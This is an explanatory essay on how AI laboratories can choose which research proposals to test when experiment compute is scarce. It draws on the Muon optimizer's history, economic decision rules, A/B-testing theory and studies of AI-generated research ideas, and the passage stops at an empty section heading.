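# Choosing which AI research ideas to test when computing power for experiments is scarce

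## Why has choosing which experiments to run become a bottleneck in AI research?

AI researchers can rarely tell from theory whether a new training method will improve a language model, so they train one model with the method and one without it, and compare the two. Each comparison occupies specialised chips for minutes, days or months. People used to think of the methods, write the code and read the results themselves. AI systems now do much of that work quickly and cheaply, and they can produce far more ideas than anyone has the chips to test, so a person or a piece of software has to choose among them.

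A research idea becomes a *proposal* once it is specific enough to test with an experiment. *Triage* means deciding which proposals to run, which to test first with less computing power, and which to drop. The computing power an experiment uses is usually measured in *GPU-hours*. One GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour.

Companies build a language model in two phases. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. In *post-training*, developers make the model useful, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Researchers compare models on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. A *research agent* is an AI system that proposes, codes, runs and interprets experiments by itself.

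### One idea, from a three-hour test to a large model

The optimizer Muon went from idea to adoption in under a year. An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters, the numbers that the model learns. AdamW had long been the standard choice for language models. Most of a model's parameters are in large matrices, and Muon was based on the idea that training may be inefficient because it changes each matrix along a few dominant directions. Muon keeps a running average M of recent updates, which can be factorised as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strength of each direction. It evens out the directions by dropping Σ and applying UVᵀ. An exact factorisation at every training step would be slow, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with a few rounds of matrix multiplication.

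Muon was first tested on a small scale in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model of 124 million parameters to a set prediction error as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Muon first appears in the record table of *modded-nanogpt*, the contest's code repository, on 4 October 2024, when it cut the record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. That run used 3.3 GPU-hours. A week later, a refined version took 22.3 minutes. Muon's inventors also tried it on a model of 1.5 billion parameters, which took 80 GPU-hours. *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost at $175, or a little over $2 per GPU-hour.

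Results like these did not justify using Muon to train a large model, because its advantage shrank when researchers at the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried it on bigger models and more data. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) traced the problem to parameters that kept growing until they strained the number format that stored them. Two changes restored the advantage: weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly toward zero at each step, and rescaling updates according to the shape of each matrix. The team then trained models of five sizes, from 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and found that Muon needed about 52% of the computation AdamW needed for the same result. Finally, they used Muon to train a model with 16 billion parameters on 5.7 trillion tokens, and compared it at 1.2 trillion tokens with an otherwise identical model trained with AdamW.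 At that point, the Muon model led clearly on the coding benchmark HumanEval (37.2 against 29.3), tied on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, and trailed on the reasoning benchmark BBH (43.2 against 45.3).

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and this 16-billion-parameter design uses only about 2.2 billion of its parameters on any one token. By a rough estimate, on H100s working at 40% of their rated speed, training the five smaller models once each would take about 500 GPU-hours in total. The AdamW twin, trained only for comparison, would take about 11,000, and the full Muon run more than 50,000.

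Model developers adopted Muon within months. varunneal, a contributor to the speedrun, names the Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5 as early examples. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model trained with Muon for most of its components to make training faster and steadier. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) adds a variant that handles parts of the attention matrices separately, which the developers of GLM 5 and Kimi K3 had also found to be an improvement.

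| Step | Staff time | Chip time |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Days to weeks of thought | None |
| Code | Days | Minutes, for debugging |
| Small test | Hours per run; seven people share credit for Muon up to this point | 3.3 GPU-hours, then 80 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model |
| Larger test | Up to four months; 28 named authors | About 500 GPU-hours per set of five models, then 11,000 and more than 50,000 |
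| Adoption | Part of the work of a whole model team | Millions of GPU-hours, which the company would spend anyway |

The staff times for the idea, the code and the small test are rough estimates, and author lists are a crude measure of labour. Even so, the cost of chips rises about ten-thousandfold from the small test to the big one, far more than the cost of staff.

Optimizer tests are worth the money because even a modest gain saves a lot of computing power. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) puts the pretraining of a large model at millions of GPU-hours. If Muon's 48% saving held on a pretraining run of 2.7 million GPU-hours, it would free about 1.3 million of them, some twenty times the estimated GPU-hours used in Moonshot's tests.

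A lab could easily have missed Muon, though. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) fitted curves to smaller runs and extrapolated them to a model of 7 billion parameters, predicting that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW. For 140 billion tokens of training, the fitted formulas give a gap of about 0.002 in the models' prediction error. The typical error of the fits was larger, at 0.003 for AdamW and 0.005 for Muon, so the extrapolation could not show which optimizer was better. A lab that relied on it would have dropped an optimizer now used to train several of the leading open models.

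### What a single design test costs

Muon's first test used unusually little compute. Post-training experiments give a better idea of how much is usually needed, and *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports its figures. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues wanted to know which of many known tricks help when a model learns mathematics by reinforcement learning. They took a model with 8 billion parameters, changed one design choice at a time, and limited each version to 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours because some choices made training unstable in longer runs. They then combined the best choices into one recipe and removed them one by one, using 16,000 GPU-hours per removal, which is almost a week on a hundred GPUs. Their longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, and the whole study took more than 400,000.

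Two of the proposals they tested had very different effects. One was to compute the model's final layer at higher numerical precision, a small code change that raised the estimated ceiling on the share of problems solved from 0.52 to 0.61. The other concerned how to normalise the reward signal, on which researchers held at least three competing opinions. All three versions performed about the same. A researcher comparing the two proposals beforehand would have had little reason to expect a large gain from the first and almost none from the second, and the chips cost the same in both cases.

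Khatri and colleagues also found that some methods led at small compute budgets but fell behind at large ones, so a small test can favor the wrong method. They conclude that without a reliable way to identify good candidates beforehand, progress in their field depends on large experiments, which most academics cannot afford. As an example of scale, they note that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent 100,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for its model R1-Zero, or 3.75% of the pretraining compute, which implies about 2.7 million GPU-hours of pretraining.

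### Which input is scarce

In economics, a *binding constraint* is the input whose shortage limits output. More of it would raise output, while more of anything else would add little. Suppose a research group has 100,000 GPU-hours a month for experiments and each test uses 4,000, so it can run 25 tests. If its staff write 20 decent proposals a month, people are the binding constraint, because some chips stand idle and another researcher would mean more results. If an AI system then raises the number of proposals to 2,000, the group can still run only 25 tests, and 1,975 proposals wait. Chips are now the binding constraint, and one more proposal helps only if it replaces a worse one among the 25.

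The larger pile of proposals may still be valuable. The best 25 of 2,000 are probably better than the best 25 of 30, but a group benefits only if it can tell which ones they are. If it picks 25 at random, it gets proposals of average quality, and if the AI's proposals are worse on average than the staff's, the group ends up worse off than before. The value of the extra proposals therefore depends on how well the group chooses, and choosing well requires some rule for weighing a proposal's promise against the computing power needed to test it.

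*Experiment compute* is chip time spent testing ideas, and it is only part of an AI company's computing power. The company also needs chips for the final training run of each model it plans to release, and for serving customers, which means running finished models to answer their requests. These three uses compete for much of the same hardware, and the company divides it among them through its budget. A company can therefore own an enormous number of chips and still be short of experiment compute. It can free up more by delaying a model or turning customers away, but both options have drawbacks.

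### Why ideas got cheaper and tests mostly did not

A language model can read the literature on optimizers, suggest a variation on Muon and write the code for it in minutes, which would take a person hours. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) says AI systems now generate analysis code almost instantaneously, and Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest new problem for those who fund science is validating a coming wave of AI-generated ideas. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT, and found that those exploring new directions often asked it to propose what to investigate.

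The cost of a training run depends mainly on how many parameters the model has and how many tokens it processes, not on who had the idea. A run of 16,000 GPU-hours costs about $35,000 at the price Muon's inventors paid, and more on newer chips. An AI system also uses compute to generate and debate ideas. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that selection therefore starts before any experiment, with the decision of what to use the next model call or simulation for.

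AI can reduce the computing power that tests need. Better code wastes fewer runs, and faster code shortens the remaining ones. In the speedrun, training the same small model on eight chips took 45 minutes in May 2024 and, by varunneal's account, about 2.2 minutes after many rounds of improvement, a drop from 6 GPU-hours to 0.3. Runs this short make a brute-force approach possible. The company Prime Intellect had research agents work on the speedrun for roughly 10,000 runs. The agents were good at tuning and combining known methods but poor at finding new ones.

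But researchers test small models mainly to learn about large ones, and results can change at larger scale, as Muon's did. Ten thousand tests at about 4,000 GPU-hours each, the lower of Khatri and colleagues' figures, would take 40 million GPU-hours, roughly fifteen times what it took to pretrain DeepSeek's model. An ordinary research budget could not cover that, however little the code costs to write.

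### Do working scientists notice the pile-up?

The broadest evidence comes from a September 2026 study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, *AI in Science*). It combined a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain with data from 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection.

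We would expect this pattern if AI had helped more with generating ideas than with testing them, but it is fairly weak evidence about AI research in particular. The scientists reported their own impressions, and nobody counted their hypotheses. They came from online panels, which may over-represent frequent AI users, as Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. For the quarter whose backlog shrank, testing seems to have kept pace or better. A longer list of hypotheses is also a problem only if the extra ones deserve a test. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study did not look at their quality, though many seemed "worth considering".

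The survey also covers all the sciences, so its 41% cannot be read as a figure for AI laboratories. For many of the respondents the obstacle is physical. A biologist, for example, has to make a protein and put it in a living system. AI researchers can propose, test and check an idea without leaving the computer, so one might expect them to clear their backlog faster than other scientists. Codreanu made the same observation about computational fields in general, but added that access to compute and the cost of large simulations still hold them back. The case that AI laboratories face the same bottleneck rests more on the prices above, since a few dollars' worth of machine reasoning can now produce a proposal that takes thousands of GPU-hours to test. A laboratory with a fixed amount of compute for experiments therefore has to decide which proposals to test, and when to choose an AI's.

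## When is a proposal worth the compute it would use?

A laboratory should run a proposal if it expects to gain more from the run than from the best other use of the same chips. Suppose a proposal has a chance p of working and would be worth V if it did. Testing it would take staff time costing w and would occupy g GPU-hours. The laboratory should run it if

p × V − w > λ × g

Here λ is the *shadow price* of compute, the value of the best experiment the laboratory gives up when it spends a GPU-hour on something else.

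The rule aims to get the most out of a fixed number of GPU-hours. The laboratory divides each proposal's expected gain after staff costs, pV − w, by the GPU-hours it needs, then runs the proposals from the highest ratio to the lowest until the hours are gone. No swap improves this list, because a proposal below the cut-off would gain less per GPU-hour than the one it replaced. The ratio at the cut-off is λ. The rule ignores the fact that a very large run may not fit into the remaining hours. If all proposals have the same payoff, staff cost and GPU-hours, they differ only in p, and the laboratory can rank them by *hit rate*, the share of executed proposals that turn out to be real improvements.

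The shadow price, λ, can be far above the rental price. A laboratory that could rent unlimited chips at $2 per GPU-hour, about what Muon's inventors paid, would keep adding experiments until the last one was worth only $2 per GPU-hour. λ stays higher when no more chips are available or when the company has already fixed its budget for experiments.

When an idea would save compute, the rule can be applied without converting anything to money. Moonshot AI's tests of Muon used roughly a twentieth of the compute that the optimizer could save in one pretraining run of 2.7 million GPU-hours. If we ignore staff costs and count an hour saved as equal to an hour spent, the tests were worth running at any chance of success above about 5%. An optimizer that saved 1% of the same run would free only 27,000 GPU-hours. Tests as large as Muon's would then use more compute than the optimizer saved, even if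 it were certain to work, unless the company trained several such models.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A laboratory receives 100 human ideas a month and can get as many AI ideas as it wants. Human ideas work 10% of the time and AI ideas 4%. Every run takes 100 GPU-hours, every success is worth the same, and ideas and staff time are free for now. The laboratory first applies a *screen*, which is a person, model or rule that ranks or rejects proposals before they get a full run. This screen passes 60% of the ideas that would work and 20% of those that wouldn't.

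Bayes' rule gives the hit rate among the ideas that pass. Of the 100 human ideas, 10 are good, and 6 of those pass. The other 90 are bad, and 18 of those pass. So 24 ideas pass in total, and 6 of them (25%) are good. The same calculation gives the hit rates for the other three groups.

| Group | Good ideas in the group | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human, passed | 6 of 24 | 25% |
| AI, passed | 24 of 216 (from 1,000 AI ideas) | 11.1% |
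| Human, rejected | 4 of 76 | 5.3% |
| AI, rejected | 16 of 784 (from 1,000 AI ideas) | 2.0% |

With 2,000 GPU-hours a month, the laboratory can test 20 ideas. It should choose all 20 from the 24 human ideas that passed, for 5 expected successes. It should test AI ideas only if it has more than the 2,400 GPU-hours a month needed to test all 24 human ideas.

With 10,000 GPU-hours, the laboratory can do 100 runs. It could test every human idea and expect 10 successes. Its best plan is to test the 24 human ideas that passed the screen and fill the other 76 places with AI ideas that passed, for an expected 6 + 8.4 = 14.4 successes. Because only 21.6% of AI ideas pass, filling 76 places takes about 352 AI proposals. The entire improvement comes from replacing the 76 rejected human ideas, which would have produced 4 successes, with AI ideas expected to produce 8.4. Without a screen, the laboratory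 should test all the human ideas, because they succeed 10% of the time, compared with 4% for AI ideas.

λ falls as the compute budget grows. Suppose each success is worth $20,000. With 2,000 GPU-hours, the next run would go to one of the four human ideas still waiting. It would produce a quarter of a success on average, worth $5,000, so λ is $50 per GPU-hour. An AI idea that passed the screen returns about $22 per GPU-hour, which is too little to be worth running. With 10,000 GPU-hours, the next run would go to another AI idea that passed, so λ falls to $22. The rejected human ideas return about $10.50, so they still aren't worth running. If the laboratory could rent unlimited chips at $2 per GPU-hour, even rejected AI ideas would be worth running, since they return about $4, and the screen would be useless.

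### How accurate the screen has to be

Bayes' rule is easier to use here with odds. The odds that an idea is good start at 1 to 9 for human ideas and 1 to 24 for AI ideas. Passing the screen multiplies either figure by the share of good ideas that pass divided by the share of bad ideas that pass, which is 3 in the example. AI ideas that pass therefore still have worse odds than human ideas that pass, however good the screen is. They need better odds than the human ideas that failed, and a weak screen cannot raise their odds enough.

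The table shows the best use of 10,000 GPU-hours with four different screens.

| Good ideas passed | Bad ideas passed | Hit rate, AI passed | Hit rate, human rejected | Best 100 runs | Expected successes | AI proposals needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 6.5% | 7.4% | 100 human | 10 | 0 |
| 60% | 20% | 11.1% | 5.3% | 24 human, 76 AI | 14.4 | 352 |
| 80% | 10% | 25% | 2.4% | 17 human, 83 AI | 28.8 | about 650 |
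| 30% | 2.5% | 33.3% | 7.4% | 5 human, 95 AI | about 35 | about 2,600 |

With the weakest screen, an unlimited supply of AI ideas adds nothing. The screen that passes 80% of good ideas and 10% of bad ones almost triples the number of successes. It would leave room for AI ideas even at 2,000 GPU-hours, because only 17 human ideas pass and three places remain.

The strictest screen rejects 70% of the good ideas but still produces the most successes. When new ideas are always available, losing a good one matters little because another will come along, but testing a bad one uses up 100 GPU-hours. A laboratory with more AI proposals than it can test should therefore care most about how many bad ones its screen lets through. Judging whether any real screen comes close to these figures requires evidence on forecasting research results.

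### What a proposal may cost

The strict screen looks best only because the original example assumes that generating AI ideas uses no compute. In that example, the AI has to write 4.6 proposals for each one that passes. Suppose each proposal takes 10 GPU-hours to write, including all the model calls for drafting and debate. Each AI run then uses 146 GPU-hours in total, and the best plan with 10,000 GPU-hours yields 11.8 successes instead of 14.4. At 24 GPU-hours per proposal, the laboratory does equally well by running the human ideas it had rejected.

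Which screen is best also depends on how much compute it takes to write each proposal. If each takes 10 GPU-hours, the strict screen requires 278 GPU-hours of writing for every AI idea it passes, and its expected successes drop from about 35 to 11.4. Expected successes for the screen that passes 80% of good ideas and 10% of bad ones drop only from 28.8 to 19.7, which makes it much better than the strict screen.

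Staff time can be weighed the same way. If each success is worth $20,000, the break-even cost is about $250 per AI proposal, far more than the few dollars spent on model calls. But if an expert has to spend an hour reading each proposal, at $100 an hour, reading all 352 costs about $35,000 and takes two people about a month. That is two-fifths of the $89,000 that the AI ideas add.

### Which proposal to run first

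In the example, the order of the runs made no difference because the laboratory used all its hours and kept every success. Order matters when a laboratory needs only one success. A laboratory choosing an optimizer for its next model will use only one for most of the training, so it can stop testing once it finds a good enough candidate.

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved this problem for a searcher facing a set of closed boxes. Each box holds an unknown reward x. Opening it costs c, and the searcher knows the probability of each possible reward. The searcher opens boxes one at a time, may stop at any point, and keeps only the best reward found. Each box has a *reservation price* z, the guaranteed reward that would leave the searcher indifferent between keeping it and paying to open the box. If opening takes no time, z is the solution of

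c = E[max(x − z, 0)]

where E means the average over the possible rewards. The right-hand side is the amount by which the box can be expected to beat a reward of z. If the result arrives only after a delay, a discount factor β below 1 reduces its value today, and the equation becomes c = β × E[max(x − z, 0)] − (1 − β) × z. The best strategy is always to open the box with the highest z, and to stop once the best reward in hand is higher than the z of every closed box.

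The ranking can be counterintuitive. In Weitzman's example, a research department wants a cheaper way to make a product and will use only one of two technologies, alpha or omega. Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. Alpha is cheaper, quicker and safer, and its average saving is much higher. But at an interest rate of 10% per period, starting with omega is worth 56.3, while starting with alpha is worth 55.9. If omega succeeds, the department never has to pay for alpha. The formula gives omega a reservation price of about 58.1 and alpha one of about 55.8.

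For a proposal that either works or fails, with no delay, the formula reduces to z = V − c/p. If all payoffs are equal, this ranks proposals by their chance of success per unit of cost, as the rule at the start of this section does when staff costs are zero. When payoffs differ, the two rankings can differ too. Suppose one proposal has a 50% chance of gaining 100, another has a 10% chance of gaining 500, and each costs 10. Their expected gains are the same, so the first rule ranks them equally. Their reservation prices are 80 and 400, so the second proposal should be tested first. An AI proposal with a low chance of success should therefore go last when payoffs and costs are equal, but not for that reason alone if its payoff would be large enough to end the search.

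Several of Weitzman's assumptions fit AI research badly, and his paper lists most of them as unrealistic. The searcher can open as many boxes as are worth opening, but a laboratory has a fixed number of GPU-hours. If the department in the example had a similar limit and could develop only one technology, it should choose alpha. The model also makes all the boxes available at the start, while new research proposals keep arriving. The searcher opens one box at a time and cannot abandon it halfway, whereas laboratories run many experiments at once and stop those that are going badly. The economist Doval points out that the model also assumes nobody can take a box without first looking inside. A laboratory can do this by adopting a method its competitors already use without testing it, which saves all the compute the test would have used.

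### Many small tests or a few large ones

A laboratory also has to decide how much compute to give each test, which the worked example fixed at 100 GPU-hours. The closest theory comes from A/B testing, in which internet companies show a product change to some users and compare the results with everyone else's. Users are the scarce input there. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, showed that the best way to divide users among tests depends on how much of the total gain comes from rare, very large successes.

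In the model, a company has a set of ideas and a fixed number of users. A test on n users measures an idea's true effect with a random error of typical size σ/√n, where σ reflects how much individual users vary, so quadrupling the users halves the error. After seeing the results, the company adopts every idea it expects to be an improvement, and the gains add up. The distribution of true effects has *fat tails* if enormous effects are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. The share of ideas with an effect larger than x then falls roughly as x^(−α), and a lower α means enormous effects are more common.

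The dividing line is α = 3. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) explain why in *A/B Testing*, an earlier draft of the paper. In a very small test, the company can trust only results several times larger than the error, so it detects only effects above a threshold T proportional to 1/√n. The total value of effects above T is proportional to T^(−(α−1)). Substituting 1/√n for T gives a test value proportional to n^((α−1)/2).

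If α is 2, the value of a test grows as √n, where n is its number of users. Splitting one test's users equally among four ideas then gives four tests worth half as much each, which doubles the total value. If α is 5, the value grows as n², so each of the four tests is worth a sixteenth as much and the total falls to a quarter. When α is below 3, the company should test every idea, and if users are scarce enough, it should give each idea the same small number of them. When α is above 3 and users are scarce, it should pick a few ideas and test them thoroughly. This calculation holds only for small tests, because extra users always bring diminishing returns once a test is large enough.

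Azevedo and colleagues estimated α from 1,466 experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing, averaging about 19 million users each. For the share of searches in which users found what they wanted, α was about 1.15, far below 3. A test with 1 million users would have had about 75% of the value of one with 20 million. If Bing had spread the same users over 20% more ideas of the same quality, its gains would have risen by about 18%. A later version of the paper, quoted in *The inequality of A/B testing*, gives 17% for that increase and reports that the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of past gains.

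The draft also describes a weak screen used in one area of Bing, where human raters assessed ideas before the A/B test and about 20% of the ideas went no further. In a preliminary analysis, the ratings were poor predictors of how ideas would do with users, so the discarded ideas were probably about as good as the rest. Bing would have done better to drop the screen and run smaller tests.

The answer is less extreme if the effects of ideas are assumed to follow a bell curve. In *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors*, Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020) calculated the best test size for a single idea when each extra unit of data costs money. In their example, a chain with 1,000 shops considers a change that it expects to reduce revenue by 5%, give or take 5 percentage points. If testing the change in every shop would cost 1% of revenue, the chain should test it in 110 shops. It should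 use 430 shops if that cost is 0.1%, and should not test the change at all if the cost is 5%. A standard statistical rule of thumb that ignores the cost gives about 890 shops in every case. A laboratory could replace the cost per shop with the shadow price of compute, and would then run smaller tests whenever good proposals were waiting. Schmit et al., in *Optimal Testing in the Experiment-Rich Regime*, make the same argument for experimenters with plenty of ideas. Highly precise tests can be very wasteful because each observation used on one idea is unavailable for the others.

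The fat-tails result suggests comparing human and AI research ideas by the best from each source as well as by the average. An AI system whose ideas usually fail but occasionally produce an advance as large as Muon could be worth more than a steady source of small gains. But a source like Prime Intellect's agents, which were better at tuning known methods than at finding new ones, would probably have a thin tail, with many small improvements and almost no large ones. A laboratory could estimate α for each source from its own records, but it would need hundreds of finished experiments because the estimate depends on a few extreme results.

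Azevedo and colleagues warn against applying Bing's numbers elsewhere, and there are good reasons not to apply them to model training. Their model treats a small test as a noisy version of a large one, so errors average out over many tests. But a small training run can also be wrong in a consistent direction. Repeating Muon's small test a thousand times would not have revealed the trouble it had on larger models. Researchers therefore have to measure how well small runs predict large ones. The model also assumes that setting up a test takes no work, while each training experiment needs code and debugging, although AI is reducing that work. Finally, the model adds up the gains from separate ideas, but training methods interact, which is why Khatri and colleagues also tested their best choices in combination.

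### AI as a way of choosing what to test

AI was a source of ideas in the worked example, but it can also screen them. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, modelled this use as a simple case of Weitzman's search. A scientist faces a huge but fixed set of candidates, such as the molecules that could be built from a list of components. A predictive model gives each candidate i a probability of success qᵢ. Every test costs c, and the first success is worth 1. The scientist ranks the candidates by qᵢ, tests them in that order while qᵢ is at least c, and stops at the first success.

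An invented example shows how better prediction helps. Suppose a success is worth 1, the compute for each test is worth 0.08, and a weak model gives four candidates chances of 30%, 20%, 10% and 5%. The first three are worth testing. If the scientist tests them in order and stops at the first success, the chance of success is 49.6% and the average number of tests is 2.3. A better model separates the candidates more sharply and gives 50%, 10%, 4% and 1%. Only two are then worth testing, but the chance of success rises to 55% and the average number of tests falls to 1.5. Expected profit, which is the chance of success minus the average value of the compute used, rises from about 0.32 to 0.43.

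Here, better prediction reduced the demand for tests. It can also increase demand by raising the expected value of some candidates enough to make them worth testing. *Superhuman science* reaches the same conclusion for innovations that pass through several stages of testing. AI that predicts well could therefore ease a shortage of experiment compute or make it worse, depending on whether it mainly rules proposals out or finds more that are worth running. Agrawal and colleagues stress the second possibility. They argue that better predictions make testing capacity more valuable, and that much of the gain from AI may never arrive unless that capacity grows too.

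Their model also compares testing candidates in sequence with testing them all at once. Testing in sequence saves money because the scientist can stop after a success. Testing in parallel saves time, but the scientist has to pay for every test, so fewer candidates are worth including. In the small case above, with the weak model, a parallel batch would contain two candidates instead of three. The third has a 10% chance of working but only a 56% chance of being needed, so its value is 0.056, below the cost of 0.08. Parallel testing makes more sense when tests are slow. A laboratory with three-minute speedrun tests can wait for each result, while one whose runs take a month will usually start several together and accept that some may prove unnecessary.

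The model fits drug discovery better than AI research. A laboratory working on language models has no fixed list of candidates, because people and AI systems keep inventing new ones. It also keeps testing after the first success, because it can use both a better optimizer and better data in the same language model.

The basic model also assumes that a test never passes a bad idea. Real tests sometimes do, and this matters more when fewer ideas work. Kohavi calculates in *seven rules of thumb for web site experimenters* that if a third of ideas work, the average across experiments at Microsoft, a statistically significant gain is real 89% of the time. If one idea in 500 works, the figure is 3.1%. Both figures are for a test that detects 80% of real improvements and passes 5% of ideas that don't work. With the same test in the worked example, a winning result would be real 84% of the time for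 human ideas that passed the screen, 67% for AI ideas that passed it, and 40% for AI ideas run without a screen. The laboratory would have to use more compute on repeat runs before trusting an AI's winners, and g should include that compute.

### When one result changes the value of the next

All the calculations so far assume that running one proposal doesn't change the chances of the others. Weitzman expected it to be better to start with a box whose contents reveal a lot about the rest, but found no simple rule for how much better. Agrawal and colleagues sketch an extension in which a scientist tests an unlikely candidate because the result will improve later predictions.

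The size of this effect can be worked out in a simple invented case. Suppose an AI system has written 30 proposals that all rely on the same untested premise. The premise has a one-in-five chance of being right. If it is right, each proposal has a 20% chance of working, and if it is wrong, none will work. Each proposal on its own has a 4% chance, far below the 11.1% of the AI ideas that passed the screen. But if the first run succeeds, the premise must be right, and the other 29 proposals jump to 20%. Each would then beat the screened AI idea it replaces by 8.9 percentage points. The first run is therefore worth

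0.04 × (1 + 29 × 0.089) ≈ 0.14 successes

which is more than the 0.11 expected from a screened AI idea. A ranking by hit rate alone would never run it.

A failure is less informative here. It lowers the chance of success for each of the other 29 from 4% to 3.3%, and it saves no compute because the laboratory was not going to run them anyway. A failure is valuable when it leads the laboratory to cancel a planned run, or when it shows what went wrong. Muon's poor results on larger models led Moonshot AI to the changes that made it usable, but a rule that counted those experiments as misses would have given them no value.

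Successful ideas change each other's value too. A second optimizer is worth much less to a laboratory that has just adopted Muon, because it would use only one of them for most of the model. A refinement of Muon is worth more, and before Muon existed nobody could have proposed it. So V should include the later proposals that a success makes possible, and the decision rule needs another term:

p × V + L − w > λ × g

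where L is the expected value of the better choices that the result allows, whether the run succeeds or fails. L is hard to estimate, and leaving it out biases the choice against unfamiliar ideas, about which a laboratory has most to learn. It should be small for the fortieth variation on a known method. AI systems can write such variations by the hundred, so a laboratory that wants to learn from its experiments should group similar proposals and run one or two from each group before paying for the rest.

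## Do AI-written proposals hold up when they are carried out?

The worked example assumed that 10% of human ideas and 4% of AI ideas would succeed. Measuring the real success rates would require carrying out every idea in a batch from each source under the same conditions. That is expensive, but two linked studies in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, come close to doing this.

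### The same ideas before and after the work

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared research ideas written by people with ideas from an AI system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They recruited more than 100 NLP researchers, of whom 49 wrote ideas and 79 reviewed the human and AI ideas without knowing which were which. Some did both. The reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, against 4.84 for the human ideas, and rated the AI ideas slightly lower for feasibility. Nobody had tried any of the ideas yet, so the scores reflected only how good they looked in a write-up.

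Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, then paid researchers to carry out some of the same ideas. Participants named their preferred topics and received a random idea from those topics, so nobody could pick the one that looked best. The 43 who finished, 19 with a human idea and 24 with an AI idea, spent an average of 103 hours writing code, running experiments and writing a short paper on the results. A new group of 58 reviewers scored the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

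| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell by between one and two points on each of the four criteria, significantly more than the human ideas' scores, which fell only on the overall criterion. The second group of reviewers may have been stricter than the first, but that would have lowered the scores of both kinds of idea.

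It is less clear that the AI ideas ended up worse than the human ones. If all 181 reviews count as separate observations, the human ideas score significantly higher on everything except novelty. But the four or five reviews of each project are not independent tests of its idea. Averaging them leaves 43 observations, and none of the differences is then significant. The AI and human scores also overlap a good deal in eight projects that Si and colleagues picked at random and published in full. The AI ideas scored 5.0, 4.8, 4.5, 4.0 and 2.3 overall, and the human ideas scored 5.3, 4.0 and 3.0.

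A laboratory choosing which ideas to test cares more about the share that score very high than about the average, and a small gap in averages can produce a large gap in that share. Across individual reviews, effectiveness scores averaged 4.84 for human ideas and 4.12 for AI ideas, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 15% of reviews of human projects would be above 7, compared with 7% of reviews of AI projects. These percentages are only a rough illustration, because some of the spread comes from disagreement among reviewers and the true gap in averages could be zero.

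Scores seem to have fallen because of the ideas rather than careless execution. Reviewers judged both groups of projects almost equally faithful to the original idea (6.48 for human ideas and 6.42 for AI ideas) and gave the code the same average mark. People working on AI ideas spent less time, 94 hours compared with 113, but they knew their topics slightly better.

Participants could change the details of an experiment but not the method. They made about three changes per project for both AI and human ideas, such as choosing a more suitable dataset, using a newer model or adding a stronger *baseline* (an existing method to compare against). The AI ideas were less realistic in the labour they required. Six of them called for human judges, whom the participants replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. One idea had excited its first reviewers partly because native speakers would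 rate the results, and a later reviewer complained that nobody had checked the results by hand. When Si and colleagues left out all six ideas, the scores of the AI ideas still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas.

Most of the drop in scores seems to come from reviewers having more information after the experiments. Beforehand, they often assumed an idea would work when they scored it. Afterwards, they could see that one method barely improved on a simple prompt, another used a lot of computing power, and a third had never been compared with a serious baseline.

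All the ideas in the study were about prompting, meaning better ways to word requests to a finished model. Such experiments need little computing power, and the results may not carry over to proposals for training a model. Of the 66 participants who started, 23 dropped out, one because the idea was too vague to carry out and the others for personal reasons.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the size of the fall in scores is a poor guide to models released in late 2026. A newer model might write ideas that hold up better, but it might also write more persuasive proposals that score higher before testing without being more likely to work.

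### Many ideas of a few kinds

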